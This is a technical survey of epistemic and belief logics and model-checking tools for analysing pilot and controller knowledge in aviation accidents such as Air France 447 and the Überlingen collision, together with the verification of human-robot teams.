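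A more recent logic, EIPCTL, handles cases where the exact transition probabilities are unknown. *Logic and Model Checking by Imprecise Probabilistic Interpreted Systems*, by Termine, Antonucci and colleagues, replaces each probability with a range, computes lower and upper bounds for the result, and shows that checking still takes polynomial time. However, EIPCTL's belief operator concerns the chance of eventually reaching a state. For a pilot, that would be the chance that the aircraft will stall at some point, not the chance that it is stalling now.

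Analysts could also use ranges in COGWED. In the example of the machine that breaks, suppose the chance of breaking at each step is between 0.05 and 0.2. With β = 0.9, the degree of belief that the machine is broken is then between 0.31 and 0.64. The rates of rare failures such as frozen probes are uncertain, so a range is more informative than a single figure because it shows whether the conclusion depends on the rate.

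None of these methods limits how much the agent can work out. Termine's thesis also proposes a logic that does. In this logic, an agent explicitly knows only what it can derive, with limited resources, from the information it is aware of. Termine treats reasoning as a search through possible deductions, each of which uses some of those resources. This is closer to the situation of a pilot with seconds to interpret a silent alarm, but Termine has not yet tested the logic experimentally.

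## Inferring from an unsafe action what the pilot did not know

The analyses of the Therac-25 and Air France 447 start from the display and derive what an operator could have concluded from it. An observer can also start from a pilot's action and infer what the pilot did not know. A pilot who pulls the nose up hard presumably thinks this is safe, so if it is not, the pilot must be missing some fact. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe formalized this inference and concluded that the pilot lacks the fact and does not realize that it is missing.

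### False beliefs and unnoticed ignorance

The operator K, as defined so far, cannot describe such a pilot. When the lamp in the one-lamp cockpit is dark, the pilot does not know that the gear is locked. The same is true in every state that looks the same, so by the definition of K, the pilot also knows about this ignorance. Logicians call the general rule negative introspection:

¬Kφ ⇒ K¬Kφ

The rule holds whenever knowledge comes from indistinguishable states. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, calls it clearly invalid for humans.

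A separate operator, B, represents belief. The pilot believes φ if φ is true in every state that the pilot considers possible. The real state may not be among them, so a belief can be false. K still uses a set of states that includes the real one, but the analyst now chooses that set instead of computing it from the display. The table describes a pilot who looks at a dark lamp and is sure that the gear is locked.

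| Gear in fact | States used for K | States used for B |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | In transit, locked | Locked |
| Locked | Locked | Locked |

While the gear is moving, this pilot believes, but does not know, that it is locked. The pilot is also unaware of not knowing, because one of the states used for K is "locked", and in that state, according to the second row, the pilot would know that the gear is locked. The second row describes the situation the pilot imagines, in which a dark lamp proves that the gear is locked.

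Ahrenbach's 2017 logic, described below, uses these axioms for knowledge and belief:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kφ ⇒ φ | Whatever the pilot knows is true |
| Bφ ⇒ ¬B¬φ | The pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite |
| Bφ ⇒ BBφ, and ¬Bφ ⇒ B¬Bφ | The pilot has correct beliefs about their own beliefs |
| Kφ ⇒ Bφ | The pilot believes whatever they know |
| Bφ ⇒ KBφ | The pilot knows what they believe |
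| Bφ ⇒ BKφ | The pilot takes every belief to be knowledge |

The first two of the three axioms linking K and B are common, and Friedman and Halpern use both in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*. The third is unusual, and the argument about accidents depends on it. The logic deliberately omits negative introspection for K but still assumes logical omniscience for both operators.

### Agent Safety Logic

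Ahrenbach and Goodloe's Agent Safety Logic, which grew out of the master's thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, adds an operator for safe action. A flight safety manual supplies the condition χ under which an action α is safe. The formula χSα means that χ is true and that the pilot can go on to perform α safely. The logic then needs an assumption about pilots:

α ⇒ B(χSα)

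In other words, a pilot performs an action only if they believe it is safe.

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) apply the argument to Air India flight 855 in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is banking, wrongly showed a bank to the right. The captain banked steeply to the left and the aircraft crashed. In the model, a steep left bank is safe only if all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank. Only the captain's did, so the condition was false and the captain could not have known it to be true. But the captain acted, and so must have believed the condition was true and, by the last axiom, believed that they knew it. Someone who believes they know something cannot also know that they don't know it. The captain was therefore ignorant of the aircraft's state and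 unaware of being ignorant.

Ahrenbach and Goodloe applied the same argument to Birgenair 301, Aeroperu 603 and Air France 447.

### One step of the Air France 447 sequence

Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, rebuilt the argument in Dynamic Agent Safety Logic. In a dynamic logic, actions are transitions that can change both the facts and what people know. Each action has a precondition that must be true for the action to be possible, and a stricter safety precondition that must be true for it to be safe. Ahrenbach assumes a minimally rational pilot, who takes an action only when they believe its safety precondition is true.

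Ahrenbach analyses the moment just after the autopilot disconnected, when the pilot flying raised the nose. Let "safe" mean that the flight controls are in normal law, the mode with stall protection, and that all three airspeed indicators show cruising speed. This is the safety precondition for a hard nose-up command. The aircraft was in alternate law 2, which lacks that protection, and the left and middle indicators showed a very low speed. The flight recorder did not store the right indicator's reading, which Ahrenbach assumes was correct.

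| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬safe | The mode and two of the readings are wrong |
| 2 | The pilot commands the nose up | Recorded input |
| 3 | B safe | Step 2 and minimal rationality |
| 4 | ¬K safe | Step 1, since only truths can be known |
| 5 | BK safe | Step 3 and Bφ ⇒ BKφ |
| 6 | ¬B¬K safe | Step 5, since beliefs do not conflict |
| 7 | ¬K¬K safe | Step 6, since the pilot believes whatever they know |

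Steps 4 and 7 together describe unnoticed ignorance. To find the missing facts, the analyst can split step 3 into its parts. A pilot who believes the whole condition believes that the aircraft is in normal law and that each indicator shows cruising speed. The analyst can then compare these beliefs with the actual configuration and find that those about the mode, the left reading and the middle reading are false.

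This list depends on the assumption that the pilot knows the manual. Alves and colleagues point out that the pilot flying may have known that the aircraft was in alternate law without knowing that this removed the stall protection. The pilot would then have been unaware of a rule about the aircraft, but the result of the derivation would still be that the pilot was mistaken about the mode.

Ahrenbach analyses two other flights in the same way. In 1992 the captain of Copa 201 had a faulty attitude indicator and rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, although a backup indicator was working. In 2013 the captain of Asiana 214 descended too fast on the approach to San Francisco after the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust automatically, had turned off. According to the derivation, the Copa captain falsely believed that the backup showed a left bank, and the Asiana captain falsely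 believed that the autothrottle was on.

### What a cockpit computer could do with the result

Ahrenbach turns the derivation into two requirements for the cockpit:

- ¬safe ⇒ K¬K safe: when an action would be unsafe, the pilot knows that they do not know it to be safe.
- ¬safe ⇒ K¬safe: when an action would be unsafe, the pilot knows that it would be.

Meeting either requirement would stop a minimally rational pilot from acting. The second implies the first, but not vice versa. (Ahrenbach therefore has the order reversed in calling "the pilot does not know that the action is unsafe" a stronger conclusion than step 7.) The first, weaker requirement is useful when sensors fail. A computer with three conflicting airspeed readings may be unable to give the pilot the true speed, but it can still warn that the speed is unreliable.

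Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that compares each control input with the current configuration. If the safety precondition is false, the monitor infers which readings the pilot has missed and dims less important information to avoid adding to the overload. When the pilot corrects the input, which Ahrenbach takes as a sign of awareness, the monitor restores the display. In 2017 Ahrenbach was building a prototype.

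The logic does not support that last step. It implies that a pilot who knows an action is unsafe will not perform it, but a pilot may also stop for another reason and then start again, as on Air France 447. A monitor should therefore keep displaying the missing fact for as long as the danger lasts.

The inference can also go wrong if a startled pilot pulls the stick back by reflex, without any belief about safety. The assumption of minimal rationality rules out such slips, so the monitor would attribute a false belief to this pilot. The warning might still help, but an accident investigator shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the pilot was thinking.

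### Objections to the axioms

Alves and colleagues rebuilt Agent Safety Logic in PVS, a program that checks proofs. They reproduced the Air India result but found it unconvincing, because the axiom α ⇒ B(χSα) does not connect the condition to the action. An analyst could replace the condition about the attitude indicators with "today is Christmas Day" and use the same proof to attribute the crash to the captain's unnoticed ignorance of the date.

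The problem is more serious than they suggest. If χ can be any statement, a pilot who takes any action must believe every statement, including both "the gear is locked" and "the gear is not locked". Another axiom rules out contradictory beliefs, so the axioms in the PVS version are inconsistent and any conclusion follows from them. Ahrenbach's dynamic logic avoids this by giving each action its own safety precondition.

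They also consider it contrived to leave negative introspection out of the axioms and then blame four accidents on its absence. But Ahrenbach and Goodloe could not have included it, because every belief would then be knowledge and no belief could be false. If the pilot believes φ, it follows, as in steps 5 to 7, that the pilot does not know that they do not know φ. With negative introspection, this implies that the pilot knows φ.

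Alves and colleagues attribute this to the axiom Bφ ⇒ BKφ, which they find poorly justified. They mention a possible compromise, requiring negative introspection only for true statements, but do not examine it. The accident results would still hold under this compromise, because the safety conditions in question were false. However, the proof in the previous paragraph would still apply to true beliefs, so a pilot who correctly guessed from a dark lamp that the gear was locked would count as knowing it.

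In 2024 Ahrenbach also dropped Bφ ⇒ BKφ, under the name "Overconfident Belief". The main reason was technical: the axiom leads to a contradiction for agents who can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. One of the proposed replacements is

Bφ ⇒ ¬K¬Kφ

This leads directly from step 3 to step 7, so the conclusion about accidents still follows. But it now depends on the assumption that nobody believes something while knowing that they do not know it. People often do this. For example, a pilot with conflicting airspeed readings may act on a best guess while knowing it is a guess.

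Two of the accidents seem to have involved crews of this kind. Alves and colleagues report that Aeroperu 603 took off with tape over its static ports, which measure air pressure, and Birgenair 301 with a wasps' nest in a Pitot tube. Both crews knew their instruments were faulty, but could not fly the aircraft safely without reliable air data. Such crews are better described as counterexamples to the axioms than as crews unaware of what they did not know.

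For Air India 855 and Air France 447, Alves and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation: the pilot acted on a false belief. This explanation is complete at step 3 of the derivation, where the pilot believes "safe" although it is false, and requires no beliefs about knowledge. They would have the automation diagnose faulty sensors or challenge the pilot's action, instead of trying to make the pilot aware of being ignorant. This remedy is better when the computer can find the fault; otherwise, the best it can offer may be a warning that nobody knows the true value.

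### Proof assistants and model checkers

Ahrenbach checked the derivation with Coq, which, like PVS, is a proof assistant, a tool for theorem proving. A model checker works on a different kind of problem:

| | Proof assistant | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst supplies | Axioms, the facts of the case, a theorem and guidance for its proof | The possible steps of the aircraft and the pilot, and a property |
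| What the program automates | Checking the proof and filling in routine steps | Searching every reachable state |
| What a success establishes | The conclusion follows from the axioms | The property holds throughout the model |
| What the analyst gets otherwise | An unfinished proof | A counterexample |

In the Air France 447 proof, Ahrenbach supplies both the configuration and the unsafe input. The proof explains this situation but contains no rules for how the aircraft got there, so an analyst cannot use it to find situations they have not already described. A model checker can generate new situations because its input is a set of rules for moving from one state to the next. The proof's advantage is its generality, since it covers every configuration and every action of the same form without listing them.

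The difference comes partly from the input, since a theorem prover can also reveal particular mode changes if the analyst gives it a model of the machine, as Butler and colleagues did.

A proof assistant does not check whether the axioms describe anything possible. PVS accepted proofs from the inconsistent axioms above, and Ahrenbach's Coq model has a similar fault. In that model, the ordinary precondition of the nose-up command is the actual configuration, and the safety precondition is normal law with cruising speeds. No state satisfies both, so the pilot can never perform this action safely. The rationality axiom then requires the pilot to believe something impossible. The analyst can fix this by allowing the pilot to command the nose up in any configuration and restricting the mode and readings only in the safety precondition.

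For comparison, Alves and colleagues built a small model of the same accident for the model checker SAL. The aircraft and the pilot are separate state machines, and the pilot's beliefs are ordinary variables that may lag behind the facts. They asked whether the aircraft could stall while the pilot's beliefs about stall protection remained consistent. SAL returned a counterexample with four steps:

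1. The Pitot tubes become blocked, the autopilot disconnects and the stall protection turns off.
2. The instruments conflict. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls the stick back.
4. The aircraft stalls. In the same step, the pilot realises that the protection is off.

This result is unsurprising, because the team had written a rule that lets a pilot with these beliefs pull the stick back. They call the example trivialised and meant it only to test whether the approach is feasible. The axiom for belief forbids only contradictory opinions, but their consistency test also excludes a pilot with no opinion about the protection.

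Even so, the SAL model is easier to check against reality, because an expert on the aircraft can read its rules one by one. The model extends an earlier method by Rushby, a member of the team, for comparing a machine with a mental model. The team still concluded that both approaches were too preliminary to recommend or reject.

### Controllers that act on beliefs

None of these models treats altitude or speed as a continuous quantity. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) combines belief with differential equations. Its logic, d4L, works forwards from what a pilot observes, through the resulting belief and action, to a proof that the aircraft stays safe.

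The logic represents the real altitude, alt, separately from the pilot's perceived altitude, altₐ, which can have a different value in each situation the pilot considers possible. Ordinary actions change only the world, while a "learning operator" changes only the pilot's beliefs, for example when the pilot reads the altimeter.

Their example is a deliberately simple aircraft that either climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second. The altimeter may read too high, but by less than ε. The pilot makes a new choice after at most T seconds, and follows two rules, with altitude in thousands of feet:

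- Descend if B(altₐ − ε > T).
- Climb if the pilot considers it possible that altₐ − ε ≤ T.

Suppose ε is 100 feet and T is one second. At a reading of 1,150 feet, the aircraft is above 1,050 feet, so the pilot may descend. At a reading of 1,050 feet, the aircraft could be as low as about 950 feet, and descending could fly it into the ground, so the pilot climbs.

Martins and colleagues prove that this aircraft never hits the ground, however often the pilot repeats the cycle. Climbing is always safe. The proof for descending has four steps:

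1. From the altimeter's known accuracy, the pilot believes that alt > altₐ − ε.
2. The pilot descends only when believing that altₐ − ε > T.
3. The pilot therefore believes that alt > T. This statement no longer mentions the perceived altitude, and in d4L such a belief is true exactly when the fact is.
4. An aircraft that starts above T and descends for at most T seconds stays above the ground.

The proof needs a limit on how far the altimeter can read too high. In an earlier example in the same paper, Martins and colleagues write the limit as alt − altₐ < ε, which only restricts how far the altimeter can read too low. With that limit, the aircraft could be far below the reading, and the proof would fail at its first step.

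The proof also requires the altimeter to stay within its stated accuracy, so it would not cover a blocked sensor with an error of thousands of feet, the kind of failure that began several of the accidents above. An analyst could add such a failure to the model, but would then need a rule that is safe without a reliable reading, such as flying straight and level.

Martins and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could prove this example without a belief operator, by treating the perceived altitude as an ordinary variable. They argue that such translations soon become error-prone. For example, a pilot might descend gently when they think the aircraft may be high enough, and quickly only when they are sure. With belief operators, the two rules differ only in whether they use "believes" or "considers possible". Without them, the analyst must remember to add the altimeter's error in one rule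 and subtract it in the other.

*Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, the CPS-VO summary of the research project, gives Air France 447 as its motivation. It suggests that one pilot thought the aircraft was flying too fast while the other thought it was stalling, and that their reasonable responses cancelled each other out. The published logic, d4L, can give each pilot a different belief about the aircraft, but it cannot express what one pilot believes about the other's beliefs, because beliefs in d4L are only about the physical world. For the same reason, it cannot express that a pilot is unaware of their own ignorance.

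## Checking teams of people and machines: the Überlingen collision

Whether an action is safe can depend on what somebody else is about to do. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft on crossing paths over southern Germany could each have avoided the other by descending. Both descended, one crew following an instruction from a machine and the other an instruction from a controller, and they collided near Überlingen. To check a team like this, an analyst needs a model in which several people and machines can hold different beliefs at the same time.

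### Two instructions seven seconds apart

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west, both at about 36,000 feet. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. TCAS first announces nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues advisories for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

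| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both aircraft. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev crew has just begun to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent. The controller does not notice the message. |
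| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. They keep descending. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board. |

A copilot in the Tupolev's cockpit who had no assigned duties pointed out that TCAS had issued an advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

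In Zurich, one controller was covering two workstations with separate screens and radio frequencies while a colleague rested. Management had tolerated this practice for years. The controller did not know that maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. The main telephone system was off for most of the last twelve minutes before the collision, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision, but could not reach Zurich by phone. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody noticed it.

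### How Brahms represents a control room

NASA researchers modelled the accident in Brahms, a language for simulating how people and machines work together. *A Synergistic and Extensible Framework for Multi-Agent System Verification* (Hunter, Raimondi and colleagues, 2013) describes the language's main elements. The table gives examples of how each could apply to a control room.

| Element | What it does | Example |
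|---|---|---|
| Fact | Records how things really are | The visual warning is off |
| Belief | Records how one agent takes things to be | The controller thinks the warning is on |
| Detectable | Lets an agent notice a fact | The controller sees two aircraft converging on the radar |
| Thoughtframe | Derives new beliefs from existing ones | Two aircraft are converging, so one must change height |
| Workframe | Starts activities when the agent has certain beliefs | If one must change height, radio its crew |
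| Activity | Takes up time, between a minimum and a maximum | Phoning Friedrichshafen |

At each step of a simulation, every agent updates its beliefs using its thoughtframes, then selects the workframe with the highest priority. The simulator then moves the clock forward to when the next activity ends and repeats the process. Timing therefore affects what agents believe. For example, a controller who is on the phone for another forty seconds may not notice a conflict on the radar until the call ends.

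*Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) presents the full model, which includes the pilots, two Zurich controllers, TCAS, the radar displays and the telephones. When the modelled controller cannot reach Friedrichshafen, an assistant spends about three minutes looking for another number. If that fails too, they discuss other options for half a minute. As a last resort, the controller radios the Airbus crew and asks them to contact the airport directly. An analyst can change the starting facts and beliefs to test other situations, such as a night with working telephones or a crew that believes TCAS should overrule the controller.

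### From one simulation to a search

A single simulation run randomly chooses how long each activity lasts, whether an uncertain update happens, and which rule goes first when several have the same priority. A model checker can explore the alternatives.

Hunter and colleagues ran a Brahms simulator inside Java PathFinder, a model checker for programs written in Java. At each choice, Java PathFinder saves the state, follows one option and later returns to try the others. For example, a rule may change a pilot's belief with 70% certainty. A standard search would follow 99 branches, one for each random number the simulator might draw. Hunter and colleagues reduced these to two, one with the update and one without. (Their printed code can draw only the numbers 1 to 98, so in simulation an update with 99% certainty always happens. The search still considers the case where it doesn't.)

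The 70% is the chance that the pilot adopts the belief, and a pilot who adopts it is completely convinced. Primiero and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the display supports a belief.

The search produces a graph in which each node records the agents' facts and beliefs. Hunter and colleagues can translate this graph for NuSMV, PRISM or SPIN, a model checker for LTL formulas. A belief can then appear in a formula like any other variable. For example,

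EF (conflict ∧ ¬B_controller conflict)

means that two aircraft can come into conflict without the controller believing it. PRISM could calculate how likely this is.

Hunter and colleagues represent a skipped update as an edge from a node back to itself. If the analyst translates this edge literally into PRISM and the node has no other exits, the model will repeat the update until it succeeds, so an update with a 70% chance would be certain to happen eventually. The analyst should give the skipped update its own node, so that the agent can continue without the new belief.

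Hunter and colleagues tried the method on a model of Air France 447. The search covered 28,648 states in two and a half minutes and showed that the modelled pilot could always correct the stall in time. But this pilot becomes aware of the stall once it passes a certain level, and the real crew never recognised theirs. The result shows that a pilot who notices the stall can recover from it, but doesn't support their broader conclusion that hardware failures did not lead to the crash.

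The Überlingen model was too large for this method. The Java simulator supported only part of the Brahms language, and storing every state would have needed a lot of memory. In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues therefore modified the main Brahms simulator to run one path after another without recording visited states, a technique called stateless model checking.

### What the Überlingen search found

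Rungta and colleagues asked when the delayed Airbus could contribute to a collision, whether a collision always followed, and whether the controller's important tasks were repeatedly interrupted. They first ran ten ordinary simulations under the conditions of the accident, counting any vertical separation below 100 feet as a collision.

| When the controller intervenes | Runs | Collisions | What happens |
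|---|---|---|---|
| Before TCAS announces traffic | 3 | 0 | TCAS takes the Tupolev's descent into account and tells the Boeing to climb |
| Between the announcement and the advisories | 5 | 2 | Both aircraft descend |
| About 10 seconds after the advisories | 2 | 0 | The Tupolev has ignored its advisory and stayed level, so the Boeing passes below it |

In the two collisions, the Tupolev began its descent at the moment TCAS issued its advisories, as in the real accident. The aircraft missed each other by more than 200 feet when the descent began five seconds earlier, and by just over 100 feet when it began four or five seconds later. An intervention that came much too late was therefore safer in this model than one that came slightly too late, because the Tupolev's pilots obeyed the controller but not TCAS.

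Rungta and colleagues then searched the same configuration, trying the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity. About a third of the resulting runs ended in a collision. In all ten simulations, the controller had finished dealing with the Airbus only after TCAS issued its advisories. The search also found runs in which the controller finished before TCAS announced the traffic, and the other two aircraft could still collide. Rungta and colleagues conclude that the Airbus made the controller's problem worse but was not the only cause.

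The proportion of collisions is not a probability, because it gives every combination of durations the same weight. The search is also not exhaustive. If an activity can last from 0 to 200 seconds, the search tries only 0, 100 and 200, but judging by the simulations, the period in which a collision can happen is less than ten seconds long. A configuration that produced no collisions might therefore still produce one at durations between the values tried.

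Each run took about 15 minutes. Rungta and colleagues estimated that generating every possible run would take a few weeks, but this seems optimistic. Two activities with 100 possible durations each would already give 10,000 combinations, which one computer would need more than three months to run.

The model was also designed to reproduce the accident. Its aircraft descend as the real ones did, and the search covers only the conditions in Zurich that night. Rungta and colleagues attribute the many collisions to the distracted controller, the missing warning and the absent colleague. To show how much each factor contributed, they would have to correct each one separately in the model and repeat the search.

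The agents in this study act on their beliefs, but the reported results concern only collisions and timing. Every belief update was certain to happen, so the search never covered cases where a controller looked at the radar and missed the conflict. Rungta and colleagues planned to add such errors later.

### Robots that respond to people's plans

Other researchers have included beliefs in the properties themselves, mainly for teams of people and robots. This required an exact definition of what a Brahms program does, which Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues first provided in 2011. In *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (2012), Stocker, Dennis and colleagues then used a program that translates Brahms models for SPIN.

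Their example is a home where a robot and another automated agent remind an elderly person about daily activities, help with them, and call a human carer if they cannot help. They checked ten properties. Hunter and colleagues later repeated the analysis and cut the total time from five minutes to one. Their search visited 7,792 states, which they condensed into a graph of 511 nodes. SPIN then checked all ten properties in two seconds.

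In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016), Webster, Dixon and colleagues applied Brahms to the Care-O-bot, a real robot that helps people at home. They modelled the robot's surroundings and its high-level planner, which decides what to do next.

*Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, a 2020 study by Webster, Dennis and colleagues, gives the clearest example of properties that refer to beliefs. An astronaut on the Moon or Mars chooses between activities such as construction and collecting rocks, and a rover has to respond. When the rover believes that the astronaut intends to build something, it adopts the goal of helping. If the astronaut changes plan, the rover abandons its current task.

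One safety requirement is that the rover film the astronaut leaving the habitat, since depressurising the airlock is risky. In linear-time notation, with F for "eventually", the formula is

G (B_astronaut leaving ⇒ F B_rover camera_on)

All the properties held:

| Requirement | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The astronaut chooses each of six activities | 440,960 | 11.7 s |
| The rover surveys alone when the astronaut does not need it | 1,348,495 | 37.9 s |
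| The rover helps with construction | 1,160,503 | 31.7 s |
| The rover films the astronaut leaving | 1,498,157 | 70.3 s |
| The rover monitors the habitat while the astronaut is inside | 1,105,121 | 30.4 s |

The filming formula is weaker than the requirement. It allows the camera to come on after the astronaut has left the airlock, and it checks only whether the rover believes the camera is on. A rover with a broken camera would pass if it still believed the camera was on. A stricter formula would require the camera to be on by a deadline.

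The first row has a different problem. Webster and colleagues wrote its property with F, which in LTL means that the astronaut chooses the activity in every run. But the astronaut has only a 25% chance of choosing construction at each opportunity, so there should be a run in which the astronaut never chooses it. They call these checks "reachability-style", which suggests they showed that each activity occurs in at least one run.

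They also had to shorten the working day from twelve hours to five because the full model took too long to check. They argue that the extra hours only repeated the same choices. This is reasonable for testing how the rover responds to each choice, but the shorter model could miss a problem that builds up over a day, such as a battery running down.

More recent work has broadened the methods. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) include PRISM in an approach that checks the results of different methods against each other. Askarpour (2020) warns in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* that task models do not always reduce the search, especially with several human operators. In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone (2025) present a modular checker for multi-agent systems that supports different logics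 and is meant to be usable by non-experts.

### Stored beliefs and computed knowledge

The B operator in the rover formulas works differently from the K operator. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes a tool that decides whether an agent believes something by looking in its program's list of beliefs, and these stored beliefs can be false. A CTLK checker instead computes K from the reachable states.

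The missing visual warning in Zurich shows why an analyst may need to model both belief and knowledge. If the model stores the controller's belief that the warning is on, a checker can find runs in which that belief is false and leads the controller to leave the radar unwatched. To determine whether the controller could have known the warning was off, the analyst has to compare what the workstation shows with the warning on and with it off. BFU found that the system gave no automatic indication that the warning was unavailable. When there was no conflict, the screen would look the same in both cases, so under the knowledge operator K, the controller could not have known from the screen. Reading the written instructions for the maintenance work would not have been enough either, because they did not explain its effects on the equipment. BFU recommended that workstations show when the warning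 is unavailable.

| | Stored belief | Computed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| When it is true | The agent's program contains the belief | The fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent |
| Can it be mistaken? | Yes | No |
| Errors it can reveal | False or out-of-date beliefs, missing rules, wrong priorities | Displays and messages that do not distinguish two situations |
| Errors it can miss | A missing indicator, if the model gives the agent the fact anyway | A false belief, or a failure to act on available information |

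Dennis reports that wrong priorities between rules are a typical error found by checking stored beliefs. For example, a robot may have one rule to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. Each rule works alone, but if the second takes priority, the robot may drive into an obstacle on the path. Checking computed knowledge would not expose this error, because the robot knows about both the obstacle and the path.

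The two approaches are connected. If a stored belief is part of the agent's local state, these requirements are equivalent:

AG (B p ⇒ p) and AG (B p ⇒ K p)

As with sound bounded knowledge, the agent holds the same belief in every state that looks the same to it, so a belief that is never false is true in all of those states. A plain temporal check can therefore show that an agent's stored beliefs about p always amount to knowledge.

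However, this result is reliable only if the model accurately represents how the agent gets its beliefs. A Brahms detectable can copy a fact directly into an agent's beliefs. If the analyst lets the controller detect that the visual warning is off, the controller will appear to know this even though no screen shows it. The local state should therefore include only information that could reach the person through a display, an alarm, a message or their own senses.

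An incomplete search also makes agents appear to know too much, because K is easier to satisfy when the search finds fewer of the states that look the same to the agent. An analyst who calculated knowledge from only the minimum, median and maximum durations could conclude that the controller knew there was no conflict, even though a duration in between would have led to a conflict with the same display on the controller's screen.

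### Who knows whose instruction prevails

Group knowledge can help an analyst decide whether a team needs better communication or better information. Once the Karlsruhe controller had seen the warning, Karlsruhe and Zurich had distributed knowledge of the conflict. But the Zurich controller did not know about it, so the centres needed a working telephone. If they had lacked distributed knowledge, a telephone call could not have helped, and they would have needed better radar or another warning system.

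Common knowledge matters when people rely on each other to follow the same rule. Let *opposed* mean that the controller and TCAS are giving a crew opposite instructions, and *TCAS_first* that the crew must then follow TCAS. If Γ contains both crews and the controller, an analyst could require

AG (opposed ⇒ C_Γ TCAS_first)

The priority of TCAS is therefore common knowledge whenever the instructions conflict. At the first level, the Tupolev crew knows that it must climb. At the second, the Boeing crew knows that the Tupolev crew knows this, and can rely on them to climb while the Boeing descends.

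The requirement probably failed at the first level. Rungta and colleagues state that pilots had to follow TCAS under the regulations when it conflicted with the controller, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports a similar position from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. But BFU found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but its description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU recommended a uniform international rule that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

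To check the formula, the analyst must include states in which the controller's instruction has priority over TCAS. If TCAS has priority in every state of the model, every agent automatically knows this, and the formula holds regardless of what is in the manuals. The model should instead allow either rule to be in force at the start and give each agent only the information about the rule in its manual and training. An agent with an ambiguous manual then considers both rules possible. With these additions, MCMAS could check the formula.

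Even if the rule is common knowledge, the controller may not know when it applies. TCAS did not send its advisories to Zurich, so the controller depended on the crews to report them. The Tupolev crew never did, and the Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the frequency was busy. BFU therefore also recommended work on sending advisories to controllers automatically. With this, the Zurich controller could have seen that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb before he repeated his instruction to descend.

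## Human properties the logics express badly or not at all

Half a minute before the Überlingen collision, an alarm sounded in the Zurich control room and nobody noticed it. If an analyst includes that alarm in the controller's local state, the modelled controller knows about the conflict. Under the knowledge modality K, operators know all the information in their local state and everything that follows from it. Real operators overlook and forget things, need time to think, and trust unreliable machines.

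Analysts who try to model these failings meet three kinds of limit:

- Expression: no formula states the property, because the logic lacks an operator for it or because psychologists have not agreed on a definition.
- Computation: a formula exists, but no algorithm can check it in general, or checking takes too long.
- Data: a tool can check the formula, but the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

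Researchers need a better logic when the current one cannot express a human property, a narrower question when checking the property takes too much computation, and experiments with people when they lack data.

### Shown but not noticed

In the cockpit with two gear lamps, the pilot's local state has so far been the lamps themselves, so the pilot knows that the gear is locked as soon as the second lamp lights. To model a pilot who may overlook it, the analyst has to separate what the lamps show from what the pilot has taken in. This adds a state in which the lamp is lit but unseen:

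| Gear | Lamps | What the pilot has taken in | Does the pilot know the gear is locked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | "Up" lit | "Up" lit | No |
| In transit | Both dark | Both dark | No |
| Locked | "Locked" lit | Both dark | No |
| Locked | "Locked" lit | "Locked" lit | Yes |

The pilot cannot tell an unseen lamp from a dark one, so the requirement AG (gear = locked ⇒ K (gear = locked)), which held with two lamps, now fails.

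A pilot who can miss the "locked" lamp coming on can also miss it going out. If the model allows this, a pilot who saw the lamp lit a minute ago cannot rule out that the gear has moved since. The pilot's local state must then also record whether the pilot is looking at the lamp now, or K (gear = locked) will be false in every state.

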